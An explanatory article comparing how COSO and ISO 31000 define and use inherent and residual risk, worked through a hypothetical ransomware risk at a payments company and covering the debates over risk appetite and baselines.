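# Inherent and Residual Risk in Enterprise Risk Management and ISO 31000

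## What do inherent risk and residual risk mean, and how does COSO use them?

Inherent risk is the level of risk an organisation would face if its management did nothing to reduce it. Residual risk is what remains after management has acted. The State of Tennessee's *Inherent and Residual Risk*, a short official guide, compares management's controls to a water filter, with inherent risk as the water above it and residual risk as the smaller pool below.

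A control is any measure that maintains or modifies a risk, such as a backup, a policy or a second signature on large payments. The size of a risk depends on its likelihood and its consequence. Likelihood is the chance that the event happens within some period, usually a year. Consequence, which accountants tend to call impact, is the harm the event does if it happens.

Most large organisations handle these estimates within enterprise risk management. *Enterprise Risk Management* (Walker and Shenkir, 2018) describes the older arrangement, in which each department managed its own risks: treasury handled currencies and interest rates, an insurance group handled fire and accidents, and the technology group handled security. From the 1990s, companies began to assess these risks together so that boards could compare them and see where one department's risk affects another's. For example, a cyberattack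 that stops a company taking payments starts as a technology problem but within days also causes cash and legal problems.

The best-known guidance on risk management comes from COSO and ISO. COSO, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, is a private American initiative named after a 1980s inquiry into fraudulent financial reporting and sponsored by five accounting, auditing and finance associations. Its first framework for the whole enterprise was *Enterprise Risk Management* (2004). The second edition came out on 6 September 2017, according to IAS Plus' *COSO’s Updated ERM Framework*, and COSO's *From Guidance to Action* (2026) added practical advice. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is a federation of national standards bodies that publishes ISO 31000. The ISO 31000 vocabulary defined residual risk as the risk remaining after treatment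 and had no entry for inherent risk.

ISO and COSO define "risk" slightly differently. ISO defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, while COSO has, since 2017, defined it as the possibility that events will occur and affect strategy and objectives. In 2004, COSO counted only harmful events as risks and called favourable ones opportunities.

### The auditor's formula

Auditors were using the term "inherent risk" well before COSO put it into a framework for managers. An auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's financial statements are free of material misstatement, meaning errors or fraud large enough to mislead a reader. Audit risk is the chance that the auditor approves statements that are materially wrong. The standard model splits it into factors:

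audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that a material misstatement arises, ignoring the company's controls. For instance, it is higher for cash sales than for sales paid by cheque. Control risk is the chance that the company's controls fail to prevent or correct a misstatement that has arisen. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests also miss it. Multiplying the three risks is correct because control risk and detection risk are conditional probabilities.

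Suppose an auditor will tolerate an audit risk of 5%, and puts inherent risk at 80% and control risk at 50%. Then

detection risk = 5% ÷ (80% × 50%) = 12.5%

at most. It may help to picture 1,000 similar audits. Material misstatements arise in 800 of them. The companies' controls deal with half, so 400 sets of accounts are still wrong when the auditor arrives. The auditor can afford to approve 50 bad sets in the 1,000, and 50 out of 400 is 12.5%. If the controls were worthless, all 800 would still be wrong, and the ceiling on detection risk would fall to 6.25%. The auditor would have to test a good deal more.

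Detection risk is the only factor the auditor can change. The auditor estimates the other two, inherent risk and control risk, to decide how much work to do.

Fairly good circumstantial evidence suggests that COSO took the idea of inherent risk from auditing. Accountants and auditors sponsor COSO, and COSO uses the same term as auditors for risk before controls. Its earlier framework, from 1992, dealt with internal control. The American Accounting Association's *COSO Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission* compares that framework with the 2004 one and describes the split into inherent and residual risk as part of the 2004 text's "sharper lens".

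COSO did not adopt the formula itself. It has no counterpart to detection risk, because a manager who estimates residual risk is not planning an audit. Residual risk is therefore closest to the product of inherent and control risk in the auditor's model, 40% in the case above, and not to audit risk, which also counts the auditor's own tests. The auditor's factors are probabilities of a misstatement, whereas COSO's risks can be anything that affects objectives and have an impact as well as a likelihood.

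To assess inherent risk, an auditor imagines the same company with the same transactions and removes only the checks on its bookkeeping. In 2004, COSO asked managers to remove much more than those checks.

### A ransomware attack on a payments system

A hypothetical example helps to compare COSO's terms. A company runs an online payments system that is exposed to ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. With no controls against ransomware, the company would expect a 40% chance of a successful attack each year and a $5m loss if one occurred. Its expected annual loss would be $2m (40% × $5m).

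The company's filters on incoming email and second login step for staff keep most attackers out, which reduces the likelihood to 10%. Its offline backups and rehearsed recovery plan shorten the outage, which reduces the loss to $2m. With these controls, the expected annual loss is 10% × $2m = $0.2m, compared with the $0.1m management would prefer.

| State of the payments system | Likelihood per year | Loss per attack | Expected annual loss | COSO's term since 2017 |
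|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls against ransomware | 40% | $5m | $2m | Inherent risk |
| Existing controls | 10% | $2m | $0.2m | Actual residual risk |
| What management prefers | not fixed | not fixed | $0.1m | Target residual risk |

The controls reduce the likelihood to a quarter of its inherent level and the loss to two fifths, so the residual risk is a tenth of the inherent risk (0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1). This loosely follows the auditor's arithmetic, with that tenth in place of control risk.

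Expected annual loss is a crude measure. A 5% chance of losing $2m and a 0.1% chance of losing $100m both come to $0.1m a year, but only the $100m loss would be likely to end the company.

### What COSO changed between 2004 and 2017

*Risk Assessment in Practice* (Curtis and Carey, 2012), which COSO commissioned, reproduces the 2004 definitions. Inherent risk was the risk an entity would face "in the absence of any actions management might take" to change its likelihood or impact. Residual risk was the risk that remained after management's response.

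COSO and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development (WBCSD) use the later wording in the glossary of their guidance on environmental, social and governance risks (COSO and WBCSD, 2018). Inherent risk is now the risk an entity would face if its management took no "direct or focused actions" to change the risk's severity. Severity is broader than likelihood and impact, and can include the time an organisation needs to recover.

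The added adjectives narrow what an assessor has to exclude. On a literal reading of the 2004 text, the assessor must exclude everything managers do that might bear on ransomware, including hiring competent engineers and locking the server room. Such a company might not have a payments system to attack. Under the 2017 wording, the assessor keeps the ordinary business and excludes only the measures aimed at the risk, so the $2m is a figure someone could at least try to estimate.

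The definition does not settle which actions count as focused. For example, a routine software update fixes faults for customers and also closes holes that attackers use, so it is unclear whether it is a focused action against ransomware. Two careful assessors could therefore arrive at different inherent risks for the same company. COSO's *Compliance Risk Management* (2020) concedes that people find "no control" situations difficult to imagine.

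COSO also divided residual risk into actual residual risk, which is the risk remaining after management has acted, and target residual risk, which is the amount an entity prefers to assume, knowing that management has acted or will act. In 2004 COSO used a single term, so a manager who wrote "residual risk: $0.1m" in a register could have meant either the risk that remained or the target.

Secondary sources mix up the editions. The Tennessee guide defines inherent risk by impact and likelihood, as COSO did in 2004, but the text it cites as COSO's revised guidance is the June 2016 consultation draft, *Aligning Risk with Strategy and Performance*. The guide takes from that draft a "new principle" about identifying "risk in execution", a phrase that Martin, an emeritus professor of accounting, also lists in a summary of the draft. COSO dropped the phrase from the final edition. In the final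 list of 20 principles, which the University of Montana's *COSO ERM Framework Overview* reproduces, the organisation simply "identifies risk". The quickest way to tell which text a source has used is to check the subtitle, which in the final edition is *Integrating with Strategy and Performance*.

Organisations use the two terms more loosely than either edition does. Curtis and Carey found that some define inherent risk as the level of risk if existing responses fail, and residual risk as the level if they work as designed. In the ransomware case, those levels are roughly $2m and $0.2m. Other organisations use "inherent" for today's level, with controls working, and "residual" for the level they expect once new measures are in place, which gives $0.2m and $0.1m. The same $0.2m is therefore residual risk in one company and inherent risk in another. Curtis and Carey do not choose between these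 usages, because the first suits checking present controls and the second suits choosing new ones. That is reasonable within a single company, but it makes a statement of "our inherent risk" close to useless between companies unless the term is defined. "Current risk" is a safer name for the level with existing controls in place.

### How appetite sets the target and a gap prompts a response

The $0.1m target comes from what COSO calls risk appetite, the types and amount of risk, on a broad level, that an organisation is willing to accept in pursuit of value. The 2004 definition, which *Understanding and Communicating Risk Appetite* (Rittenberg and Martens, 2012) quotes in full, included only "the amount". One of two further limits is risk capacity, the most risk an entity can absorb. If the payments company could not survive a $5m loss, that loss would exceed its capacity however unlikely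 it was.

Tolerance is the acceptable variation in performance around an objective, and managers usually measure it in the objective's own units. Say the company aims to settle 99.9% of payments on the day and will accept 99.5%. A week-long outage would lower the year's figure to about 98%, well outside tolerance, whatever the cost in dollars.

Management has to use judgement to turn risk appetite into a figure for one risk, because appetite statements tend to be broad. For example, COSO and WBCSD quote the Gold Coast Waterways Authority in Australia, which declares a "low risk appetite" for activities that endanger people using the waterways. COSO notes that organisations do not typically define either appetite or tolerance for a specific risk. COSO and WBCSD outline one method, which is to start from a total that the organisation will bear and allocate it among categories. A board that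 accepts $1m a year of expected operational losses might allot a tenth of it, or $0.1m, to ransomware.

Under COSO's scheme, actual residual risk is $0.2m a year against a target of $0.1m, which leaves a gap of $0.1m a year. COSO and WBCSD write that entities typically accept or pursue a risk whose severity is within their appetite, and avoid, reduce or share one whose severity exceeds it. Curtis and Carey's 2012 list has only four responses and omits "pursue", which means taking on more risk for better performance. The 2016 draft already included it.

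For the payments company the options look like this:

- **Reduce:** halve the likelihood to 5%, or halve the loss to $1m. Either brings the expected annual loss to $0.1m. A control that costs more than $0.1m a year would cost more than it saves on this measure.
- **Share:** buy insurance that pays half of any loss. The company's own expected loss falls to $0.1m, before the premium.
- **Avoid:** stop running the payments system, and give up the income from it.
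- **Accept:** leave the controls as they are, which at $0.2m means that someone with authority has agreed to exceed the target or to raise it.
- **Pursue:** open the system to more merchants in the hope of more revenue. This would make sense only if the risk were below the target, with room to spare.

That subtraction does not use inherent risk, so the gap would be $0.1m whether the inherent figure were $2m or $20m. COSO uses the inherent figure to show what the responses achieve. Here the existing controls prevent $1.8m of losses a year, if the $2m is right. COSO and WBCSD add that comparing inherent and residual risk can reveal redundant responses, which make no measurable difference to severity. They also give the example of Eskom, the South African electricity company, which plots its main risks on a grid of likelihood against consequence, first at their inherent rating and again at the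 target rating management hopes to reach.

### The case against risk appetite

If risk appetite is a muddled idea, the target is arbitrary and so is the gap. Marshall, Ojiako and Chipulu (2019) argue in *A Futility, Perversity and Jeopardy Critique of ‘Risk Appetite’* that it is at least partly muddled. They consider the phrase itself a category error, because people have appetites for rewards, and a risk is either a threat to a reward or something people take on to get it. They think the phrase could also do harm, because a manager who can earn the same return at lower risk will normally take the lower risk unless told that their appetite should be higher.

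COSO's definition of risk appetite mostly avoids this problem because it concerns the risk an organisation is willing to accept "in pursuit of value". A payments company, for example, accepts some exposure to ransomware because it wants the revenue from online payments. Marshall and colleagues accept a similar reading, but they worry that people in companies may talk about risk appetite without any of this nuance, which is a complaint about a misleading name.

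The rest of their case follows the economist Albert Hirschman's scheme for classifying arguments against reform. The futility argument is that risk appetite cannot work, because an organisation anticipates only some of the risks it runs and its own people keep creating new ones. Their example is the British bank HBOS, where the head of regulatory risk was eventually dismissed after reporting that sales growth was unsustainable. The perversity argument is that limits may provoke the behaviour they are meant to prevent, as managers who resent them take risks out of sight. The jeopardy argument is that a discredited metaphor could put senior managers off better tools, such as scenario workshops and Monte Carlo simulation (running a model thousands of times with random inputs).

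They are particularly suspicious of talk about "gaps" between real and ideal exposure, such as COSO's $0.1m. They argue that an organisation can work backwards from its declared risk appetite to an assessment that fits it. In the ransomware case, an assessor under pressure could close the gap without any change to the servers by entering a likelihood of 5% instead of last year's 10%. Actual residual risk would then be recorded as $0.1m.

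This theoretical paper draws on research about personality and on banking scandals, and does not compare companies that declare a risk appetite with those that do not. The perversity argument depends heavily on cultures where taking risks is part of a person's professional identity, which seems to fit a trading floor much better than a team deciding how often to test its backups.

Defenders of risk appetite give answers of uneven quality. COSO (2020) called it a critical link between setting strategy and achieving performance. A textbook chapter, *Risk Appetite*, notes that the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulators, advises boards to approve and review a statement of appetite and tolerance. These endorsements show that the idea is respectable but don't establish whether it works.

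Rittenberg and Martens argue more convincingly that an organisation that declines to discuss its risk appetite still has one, and leaves its staff to infer it from vague comments. Had banks stated an appetite for mortgage-backed securities before the 2008 crisis, they suggest, boards would probably have asked what would happen if defaults departed from the historical model. This is speculation, in a paper that COSO commissioned and its former chair co-wrote, but the reasoning holds up without the example. An assessor can shade a likelihood from 10% to 5% under any system, but with a written target the shading at least has to happen on paper, where a later reviewer can ask what changed.

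Marshall and colleagues would also keep the concept, which they conclude remains a valuable tool but needs development as a means of changing behaviour. The evidence so far suggests treating the $0.1m gap as a reason to ask questions, and putting little trust in its size when the people who own the risk also supplied the estimates. For compliance risks, COSO advises avoiding self-assessment and using several assessors from different disciplines.

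## How does ISO 31000 decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable?

ISO 31000 leaves each organisation to decide how much risk is acceptable. The organisation sets its criteria in advance, estimates its current risk with existing controls in place, and compares the two. If the risk does not meet the criteria, the organisation modifies the risk and compares again. The payments company would therefore start from its current figure of $0.2m a year, and would not need to calculate the $2m inherent figure.

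ISO's general documents on risk share the same main title, so it is safer to identify them by number. ISO 31000 contains the guidelines, and Guide 73 was the accompanying vocabulary. ISO's *Risk management* (2009), the first edition of ISO 31000, takes its definitions from Guide 73. ISO did not intend that edition for certification, so a company could not offer an ISO 31000 certificate as proof that its remaining risk was acceptable.

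### Residual risk and the risks nobody has thought of

The 2009 definition of residual risk is "risk remaining after risk treatment", where treatment means any process that modifies a risk. ISO adds in two notes that residual risk can contain unidentified risk and that it is also called "retained risk".

The note about unidentified risk casts doubt on any claim to have measured residual risk, because people can estimate the likelihood and consequence only of events they have thought of. ISO (2007), a committee draft of ISO 31000, warns that a risk missed during identification is left out of all further analysis.

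Suppose the payments company reduces its expected loss from ransomware to $0.08m a year, but nobody has noticed that attackers could also get in through the contractor that services the building's heating. If that route carries a 1% chance each year of a $3m loss, it adds $0.03m, so the true figure is $0.11m, while the company's records still show $0.08m.

A residual figure is therefore an estimate of only the residual risk that people have identified. If they have missed harmful events, the figure will be too low, and they can't tell from it by how much. ISO's definition of residual risk allows for this, because ISO uses a separate term, level of risk, for the magnitude of a risk. Residual risk is the risk that remains, whether or not anyone knows its level.

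The synonym "retained risk" fits unidentified risk less well. In 2009 ISO described retaining a risk as something an organisation does "by informed decision", and nobody can make an informed decision about a risk they have not identified. ISO (2007), the committee draft of Guide 73, had allowed an organisation to retain a risk "either by choice or by default", which would cover the heating contractor's case. ISO tightened this wording in the final text but kept the synonym. "Residual risk" is the better term, because "retained risk" suggests that someone has agreed to all of it.

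### Setting the criteria

An organisation decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable by comparing it with its risk criteria, the terms of reference for judging how significant a risk is. It bases these criteria on its objectives and circumstances, and sometimes on laws, standards or its own policies. In the 2007 draft of ISO 31000, ISO told organisations to develop their criteria at the start of the process and keep reviewing them.

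Risk criteria include more than a threshold. According to that draft, an organisation should also consider how to define likelihood, which consequences to count and how to measure them, what period to use, and how to work out the level of risk. The draft lists "the level at which risk becomes acceptable" separately from the level that may require treatment, which allows for a middle band where managers monitor the risk but do not yet spend money on it.

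The payments company could decide that an expected annual loss from ransomware of $0.1m or less is acceptable. Its target residual risk under COSO was also $0.1m, but that was the amount of risk it preferred to take, whereas this criterion is a maximum. If the expected loss were $0.08m, a COSO user might ask whether the company could take slightly more risk in return for more revenue, while an ISO user would record that the risk met the criterion.

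Expected annual loss is a crude measure, but an organisation can also correct for this by using several criteria. The company might add a criterion that no single attack may cost more than $1m. A 0.1% chance of losing $100m would then fail, although it passes the annual test.

The draft also raises the question of whether to consider risks in combination. If the board accepts a total of $1m a year in expected operational losses, and the company has 15 operational risks of $0.09m each, every risk passes a $0.1m test, but together they come to $1.35m, which is more than the board accepts.

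Some criteria have no fixed threshold. The draft of Guide 73 includes ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable", which ISO describes as a concept for risks with significant health, safety or environmental consequences. If the company applied ALARP to ransomware, it would have to keep adding controls even after reaching $0.08m, for as long as they were reasonably practicable. For example, it would be hard to justify refusing a $5,000 change that saved $20,000 a year.

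ISO's *Risk management* (2018), the second edition of ISO 31000, has top management establish the amount and type of risk that the organisation may or may not take, and this guides the criteria. This is very close to COSO's risk appetite, though ISO 31000 does not use that term. The objection that people can work backwards from a declared appetite therefore also applies to ISO's criteria, although setting the criteria first makes it harder to change the threshold for acceptable risk unnoticed.

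### Identifying, analysing and evaluating the risk

Once the criteria are set, the company identifies sources of risk, events, their causes and their possible consequences. The 2007 draft of the standard includes risks outside the organisation's control and the risks of not pursuing an opportunity. For the payments company, the latter might include losing merchants to a rival because security checks have made its system too slow.

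Analysis then produces the level of risk. Under the draft, analysts take account of existing controls and how effective they are, so the company starts from $0.2m. They also tell decision makers how confident they are and where experts disagree, because disagreement can change whether the risk is acceptable. If one expert puts the likelihood of an attack at 4% and another at 15%, the expected annual loss is $0.08m on the first estimate and $0.3m on the second. The company would pass the $0.1m test on the first estimate, but the second is three times the limit.

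In risk evaluation, the company compares the results of the analysis with its criteria to decide whether the risk is acceptable or tolerable. At a 10% chance of an attack each year, the ransomware risk exceeds both limits. The expected loss of $0.2m a year is above the $0.1m limit, and the $2m loss from a single attack is above the $1m ceiling. ISO notes that evaluation assists in the decision about treatment, but managers still have to choose the treatment, and they may choose to accept the risk.

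### Seven ways to treat a risk

The 2009 edition has seven treatment options, which fit fairly neatly into the five responses in COSO's current scheme.

| ISO's treatment option (2009) | Example for the payments company | Nearest COSO response |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the risk by not starting or continuing the activity | Close the payments system | Avoid |
| Take or increase risk to pursue an opportunity | Open the system to more merchants | Pursue |
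| Remove the risk source | Retire an old server that attackers can reach from the internet | Reduce |
| Change the likelihood | Install stricter email filters | Reduce |
| Change the consequences | Make more frequent offline backups | Reduce |
| Share the risk with another party | Buy insurance | Share |
| Retain the risk by informed decision | Have the responsible manager accept $0.2m a year | Accept |

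The draft of Guide 73 had only six options, without the removal of a risk source.

Because retaining a risk counts as treatment, the company could make its $0.2m risk residual without changing any servers. The manager with the authority to retain it would only need to make an informed decision to do so. Calling a risk "residual" therefore does not show that anyone has reduced it. The $0.2m risk would still exceed the company's criteria, and a careful record would show who had accepted it and why.

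Suppose the company chooses to change the consequences. Its existing offline backups can be up to a week old, so after an attack staff might have to reconstruct seven days of payments. The company adds a second set of offline backups and updates it every night. The likelihood of a successful attack stays at 10%, but the expected loss from one falls from $2m to $0.8m.

### Judging what remains

The remaining expected loss is 10% × $0.8m = $0.08m a year. This is below the $0.1m criterion, and an $0.8m attack is below the $1m ceiling, so the company can accept the residual risk.

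Halving the likelihood would also have met the annual criterion, but a successful attack would still have cost $2m. If the company had set only the annual criterion, the two treatments would have looked almost equally good.

ISO cautions that controls may not always have the effect people intend or assume. Suppose the new backups sometimes fail when staff try to restore them, and that the loss then returns to $2m. If *p* is the chance of failure, the average loss per attack in millions of dollars is

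0.8 × (1 − *p*) + 2 × *p* = 0.8 + 1.2*p*

The company meets its annual criterion only if that average is no more than $1m, so *p* can be at most one in six. If *p* is one in four, the average loss is $1.1m and the expected annual loss is $0.11m, so the risk fails again. The $1m ceiling is stricter, because a single failed restoration breaches it. The company would learn much more about its residual risk from a few practice restorations than from further discussion of the $0.08m figure.

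The process therefore continues after the company accepts the risk. According to the introduction to the 2009 edition, organisations monitor and review both the risk and the controls to make sure no further treatment is required. Treatment can also create new risks. A thief could steal the second set of backups, which contains customers' payment records, so the company has to put that risk through the same steps.

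### Two terms that ISO drafted and dropped

ISO briefly had draft terms for all three of the company's figures. *Risk management* (2002), the first edition of Guide 73, which ISO produced jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission, listed 29 terms, including residual risk but not inherent risk. The draft of a new edition that the working group circulated in June 2007 listed 67 terms.

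The additions included "absolute risk", the level of risk without taking existing controls into account, and "managed risk", the level with those controls. The draft kept residual risk for what remains after treatment. This is how the terms apply to the payments company:

| Expected annual loss | Controls included | Term in the 2007 draft | COSO's term since 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2m | None against ransomware | Absolute risk | Inherent risk |
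| $0.2m | Existing controls | Managed risk | Actual residual risk |
| $0.08m | Existing controls and nightly backups | Residual risk | Actual residual risk, once the backups are working |

Absolute risk is nearly the same idea as COSO's inherent risk. The draft's notes describe controls as actions "designed to minimize risk", which leaves the same doubt about routine software updates as COSO's later wording does.

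People are most likely to misunderstand each other about the middle row. Before the company installs the nightly backups, a COSO user would call $0.2m the residual risk, while someone following the draft would call it managed risk and reserve "residual" for the $0.08m. Two colleagues could therefore report different residual risks even though they agree on the facts. Once the backups are running, both would call $0.08m the residual risk.

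The draft was not consistent on this point either. In a note on heat maps, which plot an organisation's main risks by likelihood and consequence, ISO wrote that users could plot absolute risks or "the residual risks, when response measures are in place". But the draft defined the risk with existing measures in place as managed risk. The slip is understandable, because the company's email filters and first set of backups were once new treatments, so $0.2m was the residual risk after an earlier round. In the same way, this year's $0.08m will be next year's current risk. It would help if registers gave the date of every residual figure and listed the controls it takes into account.

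The finished edition of ISO's Guide 73, *Risk management: Vocabulary* (2009), replaced the 2002 guide. Residual risk is the only one of the draft's three terms among the definitions that ISO 31000:2009 took from it. It is unclear why the working group dropped managed risk and absolute risk. Managed risk was probably redundant, since an analysis that accounts for existing controls already produces the managed level. That explanation doesn't work for absolute risk, because no other term in the 2009 standard covers the level of risk without controls.

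### What changed after 2009

The 2009 edition of ISO 31000 defined more than two dozen terms. The 2018 edition defines eight: risk, risk management, stakeholder, risk source, event, consequence, likelihood and control. It does not define residual risk, risk criteria, risk evaluation or risk treatment, although it has a clause on each of the last three.

This was mainly an editorial change. The Auditor Online reported during the revision that ISO was simplifying the standard's language and moving some terms to Guide 73, to be read alongside it. Guide 73 already contained the definitions that ISO 31000:2009 had reproduced, so moving those terms meant no longer repeating them in the standard. Continuity Forum's *Revision of ISO 31000 Risk Management Guidelines* describes the final draft as not dramatically different from the 2009 version and as keeping every step of the process. The published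 table of contents lists the steps in the same order, from defining criteria through identification, analysis, evaluation and treatment to monitoring and review.

The 2018 edition of ISO 31000 changed the definition of a control, which affects what people count as one. In 2009 a control was a measure "that is modifying risk", while in 2018 it became one that "maintains and/or modifies" risk. Monthly security updates may only keep the likelihood of an attack at 10% each year, because attackers keep finding new faults. These updates are clearly a control under the 2018 wording, and if a company stopped them, its $0.2m figure would soon be out of date.

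In February 2022, ISO published a separate vocabulary as a full standard, *Risk management* (ISO 31073:2022), which refers readers to ISO 31000:2018 for principles and guidelines. ISO intends people to prefer its definitions when they discuss risks that organisations face, but accepts that a discipline may need to use its own terms instead. A company that writes "residual risk" into a contract or policy should therefore name the vocabulary it is using.

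ISO is preparing a third edition of ISO 31000. Work began on 11 October 2024, according to DIN's *Risk management*, a project page from the German standards body. The committee draft, ISO's *Risk management* (2026), went out for study and ballot on 7 January 2026, and the ISO comment period closed on 1 March. In the previous revision, ISO released a draft international standard for public comment before publishing the final version.

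The ISO committee responsible for the revision has a group that coordinates terminology, and its liaison partners include the International Federation of Accountants and the Institute of Internal Auditors. People who use the auditors' vocabulary can therefore take part in the discussion. The summary of the new draft on ISO's page for *Risk management* is still the text for the 2018 edition, so it doesn't indicate whether residual risk will return to the definitions.

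## Is inherent risk a sound baseline?

ISO 31000 does not use the concept of inherent risk, and some practitioners think organisations should stop using it too. Their objections are strongest against the common practice of using inherent risk to show how much controls have reduced risk. Inherent risk is more useful for identifying the controls whose loss would do the most harm, because a rough estimate is often enough for that.

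### What does "no controls" leave in place?

COSO's definitions leave some doubt about which controls an assessor should assume are absent. *Inherent Risk*, a blog post by the risk-management company Protecht, describes the same difficulty in workshops on building security. Participants could assume that only the guards and cameras were missing, or that the doors, windows and walls were missing too.

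Suppose one assessor removes only the measures aimed at ransomware and arrives at $2m a year. A stricter colleague also removes the locks on the server room, the laws against extortion and the skill of the engineers, and concludes that a $10m attack would be certain every year. The share of the risk that the controls appear to remove is

reduction = 1 − (current risk ÷ inherent risk)

The reduction from inherent to residual risk is 90% with the $2m baseline and 98% with the $10m one, although the company still expects to lose $0.2m a year in both cases. A manager can therefore report a larger reduction just by using a more pessimistic assessor. Walter Ehrlich, writing in the Institute of Risk Management South Africa's *Inherent Risk*, suspects that some executives use this reduction to congratulate themselves.

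Protecht recommends listing the controls before estimating anything. The list includes only specific actions by the organisation, and the assessor assumes away nothing else. Doors and windows stay, because a building would have them anyway. Similarly, Risktec's *Inherently Confusing*, an article from a safety consultancy, says it would be perverse to assess a fuel tank by assuming that there is no tank and the fuel is lying in a puddle on the floor.

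Under this approach, the baseline includes the laws, because the company did not pass them, and it also includes the engineers' general skill. It excludes the filters and the second login step. Backups are harder to classify, since the company would probably keep some in case a disk failed, and routine software updates are as hard to classify as they were under COSO's 2017 wording. But once the assessor has listed the controls to exclude, the $2m is clearly defined as the expected loss without them.

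This mostly solves the problem for one company in one year. Two companies' figures are still not comparable if their lists differ. The figure can also change when the risk has not. If next year's assessor adds software updates to the list, inherent risk will rise even though the attackers and the payments system are the same. The list should therefore appear beside the figure in the register.

### Where the figure comes from

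Few companies run a payments system with no protection, so records of past attacks come mostly from companies that had controls. Risktec warns that incident frequencies from an industry's history may already reflect residual risk. For cranes, it suggests counting the causes of an accident, such as broken ropes and failed brakes, instead of dropped loads. The equivalent for ransomware would be counting attempted attacks.

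Protecht, which defends inherent risk, concedes that nobody can determine the inherent likelihood of a deliberate act such as fraud, because it depends partly on how many people are dishonest. Ransomware attacks are also deliberate, so the 40% likelihood is the weakest number in the example, and the $2m figure depends on it.

The risk blog Causal Capital proposes calculating inherent risk from data on how well the controls perform. If tests show that the filters and login step together stop three quarters of attacks, a current likelihood of 10% implies an inherent likelihood of 10% ÷ 25% = 40%. This is better than asking workshop participants to imagine a world without controls, but the 40% is still a guess if the three-quarters figure doesn't come from tests.

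The consultancy Paladin Risk makes much the same complaint in *The Inherent Risk Fallacy*, using the example of corruption among council officials who approve building applications. Assessors rate the risk "high" without controls and "medium" with them, then take the difference as proof that the controls work, even though both ratings are guesses. A year without incidents proves little either, because the council may have been lucky. Paladin Risk would give every control an owner and measure the control's performance directly. That is the right remedy if the aim is to find out whether controls work.

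### When two controls overlap

People also use the reduction to judge how much each control reduces risk. Suppose the backups work in every case, so a successful attack costs $2m, and the filters and the login step stop many of the same attackers.

| Controls against break-ins | Likelihood per year | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40% | $0.8m |
| Login step only | 20% | $0.4m |
| Filters only | 15% | $0.3m |
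| Both | 10% | $0.2m |

Together the two controls save $0.6m a year, but which one looks more valuable depends on the order in which the assessor removes them. If the assessor removes the filters first, the expected loss rises from $0.2m to $0.4m, and removing the login step then raises it to $0.8m, so the filters get credit for $0.2m and the login step for $0.4m. In the opposite order, the login step gets credit for $0.1m and the filters for $0.5m.

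Part of this would happen even if the controls didn't overlap, because halving a large risk saves more dollars than halving a small one. Measuring the reduction as a percentage would remove that effect if the controls worked independently, but here they do not. The filters alone cut the likelihood by 62.5%, from 40% to 15%, but they cut it by only half when the login step is already in place.

One reply is to average the results from the two orders, which credits the filters with $0.35m and the login step with $0.25m. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value, and its shares always add up to the total. But it is hard to see how a manager would use it. A manager deciding whether to stop paying for the filters needs to know how much more the company would lose each year without them if everything else stayed the same, which is $0.2m. That calculation starts from current risk and does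 not need the inherent figure.

The total is $0.6m in any order, so overlap is a reason not to divide up the credit, but it does not affect the baseline.

### A word with an older meaning

In ordinary English, an inherent quality is permanent and inseparable from a thing. IRMSA's article cites two critics who object to COSO's usage on this ground. Carl Gibson, in *The nonsense of inherent risk* (2023), traces the idea back more than a century and argues that auditors and risk managers have given it a quite different meaning. Dali (2023) would keep the term for risks that belong to the nature of a product, activity or place. Ehrlich gives the example of dynamite. Careful storage affects where and when it explodes, but nobody can remove its capacity to explode.

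Outdoor instructors and their lawyers already use the term this way. The Wilderness Risk Management Conference's *Inherent Risks* defines inherent risks as those that nobody can remove without changing the basic nature of an activity, such as some falls in horse riding. By that definition, most of the payments company's $2m is not inherent, because ordinary controls remove nine tenths of it. The inherent part would be whatever remains for any company that takes payments on computers outsiders can reach.

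The complaint about the name is fair, since a board member who reads "inherent" in its everyday sense might conclude that nothing can be done about the $2m. But professions often give ordinary words technical meanings, and a definition at the top of the register would prevent most of the confusion.

Ehrlich proposes "gross risk" instead, but defines it first as the level of risk if the main controls fail and later as the level with all controls removed. If the company's main controls are the filters and the login step, gross risk is $0.8m by the first definition and $2m by the second. The new term therefore does not solve the baseline problem. Ehrlich also calls COSO's definition "simply wrong", but quotes the 2004 wording and dates it 2017. The actual 2017 wording, which excludes only direct or focused actions, is less open to the criticism.

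Ehrlich also states, without giving a source, that ISO 31000 does not define inherent risk because the experts on ISO's risk committee could not reach consensus. Causal Capital quotes an unnamed member of the ISO 31000 working group as saying that they avoided inherent risk "like the plague" and chose to evaluate existing risk with existing controls. This sounds more like a deliberate choice than a failure to agree, and it fits the history of the 2007 draft, which had a term for nearly the same idea before ISO dropped it. But the group may have chosen to avoid the subject because its members disagreed about it, so Ehrlich's explanation is still plausible, though unconfirmed.

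### What the measure is good for

Suppose the payments company also expects to lose $0.2m a year from flooding at its offices, and would lose $0.25m without flood controls. A register that lists only current risk ranks flooding and ransomware equally. But a board would want to know that if the controls failed, the expected loss from ransomware would be ten times as high, while the loss from flooding would rise by only a quarter.

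Protecht uses inherent risk to identify the controls a company cannot do without, choose which ones auditors should test, and pick scenarios for stress tests. The European Court of Auditors, which audits the European Union's finances, has its auditors make a preliminary assessment of inherent risk across a whole policy area or organisation so that they can plan the audit around the riskiest parts.

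Risktec also describes using inherent risk for screening. If a hazard would be acceptable with no controls, nobody needs to spend time assessing its controls. For example, a risk with an inherent level of $0.05m a year already meets the payments company's $0.1m criterion. A crude baseline is good enough for screening, provided it errs on the high side, because an estimate that is too high leads at worst to an unnecessary assessment. But in a report on how well the controls work, the same error makes them look more effective than they are.

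Most of these uses come down to asking what would happen if controls failed. The company can also ask that directly, by modelling the failure of named controls:

| What fails | Likelihood per year | Loss per attack | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | $2m | $0.2m |
| Login step | 15% | $2m | $0.3m |
| Email filters | 20% | $2m | $0.4m |
| Backups and recovery plan | 10% | $5m | $0.5m |
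| Filters, backups and recovery plan | 20% | $5m | $1m |
| All of them | 40% | $5m | $2m |

Inherent risk is the last row, but the rows above it are more useful for most decisions. For instance, they suggest that the company should test its backups before its filters, because losing the backups would cost more. They are also easier to estimate, since each describes a situation close to the present one. The company might have records from a day when the filters were down, but it will have none from a year without any protection.

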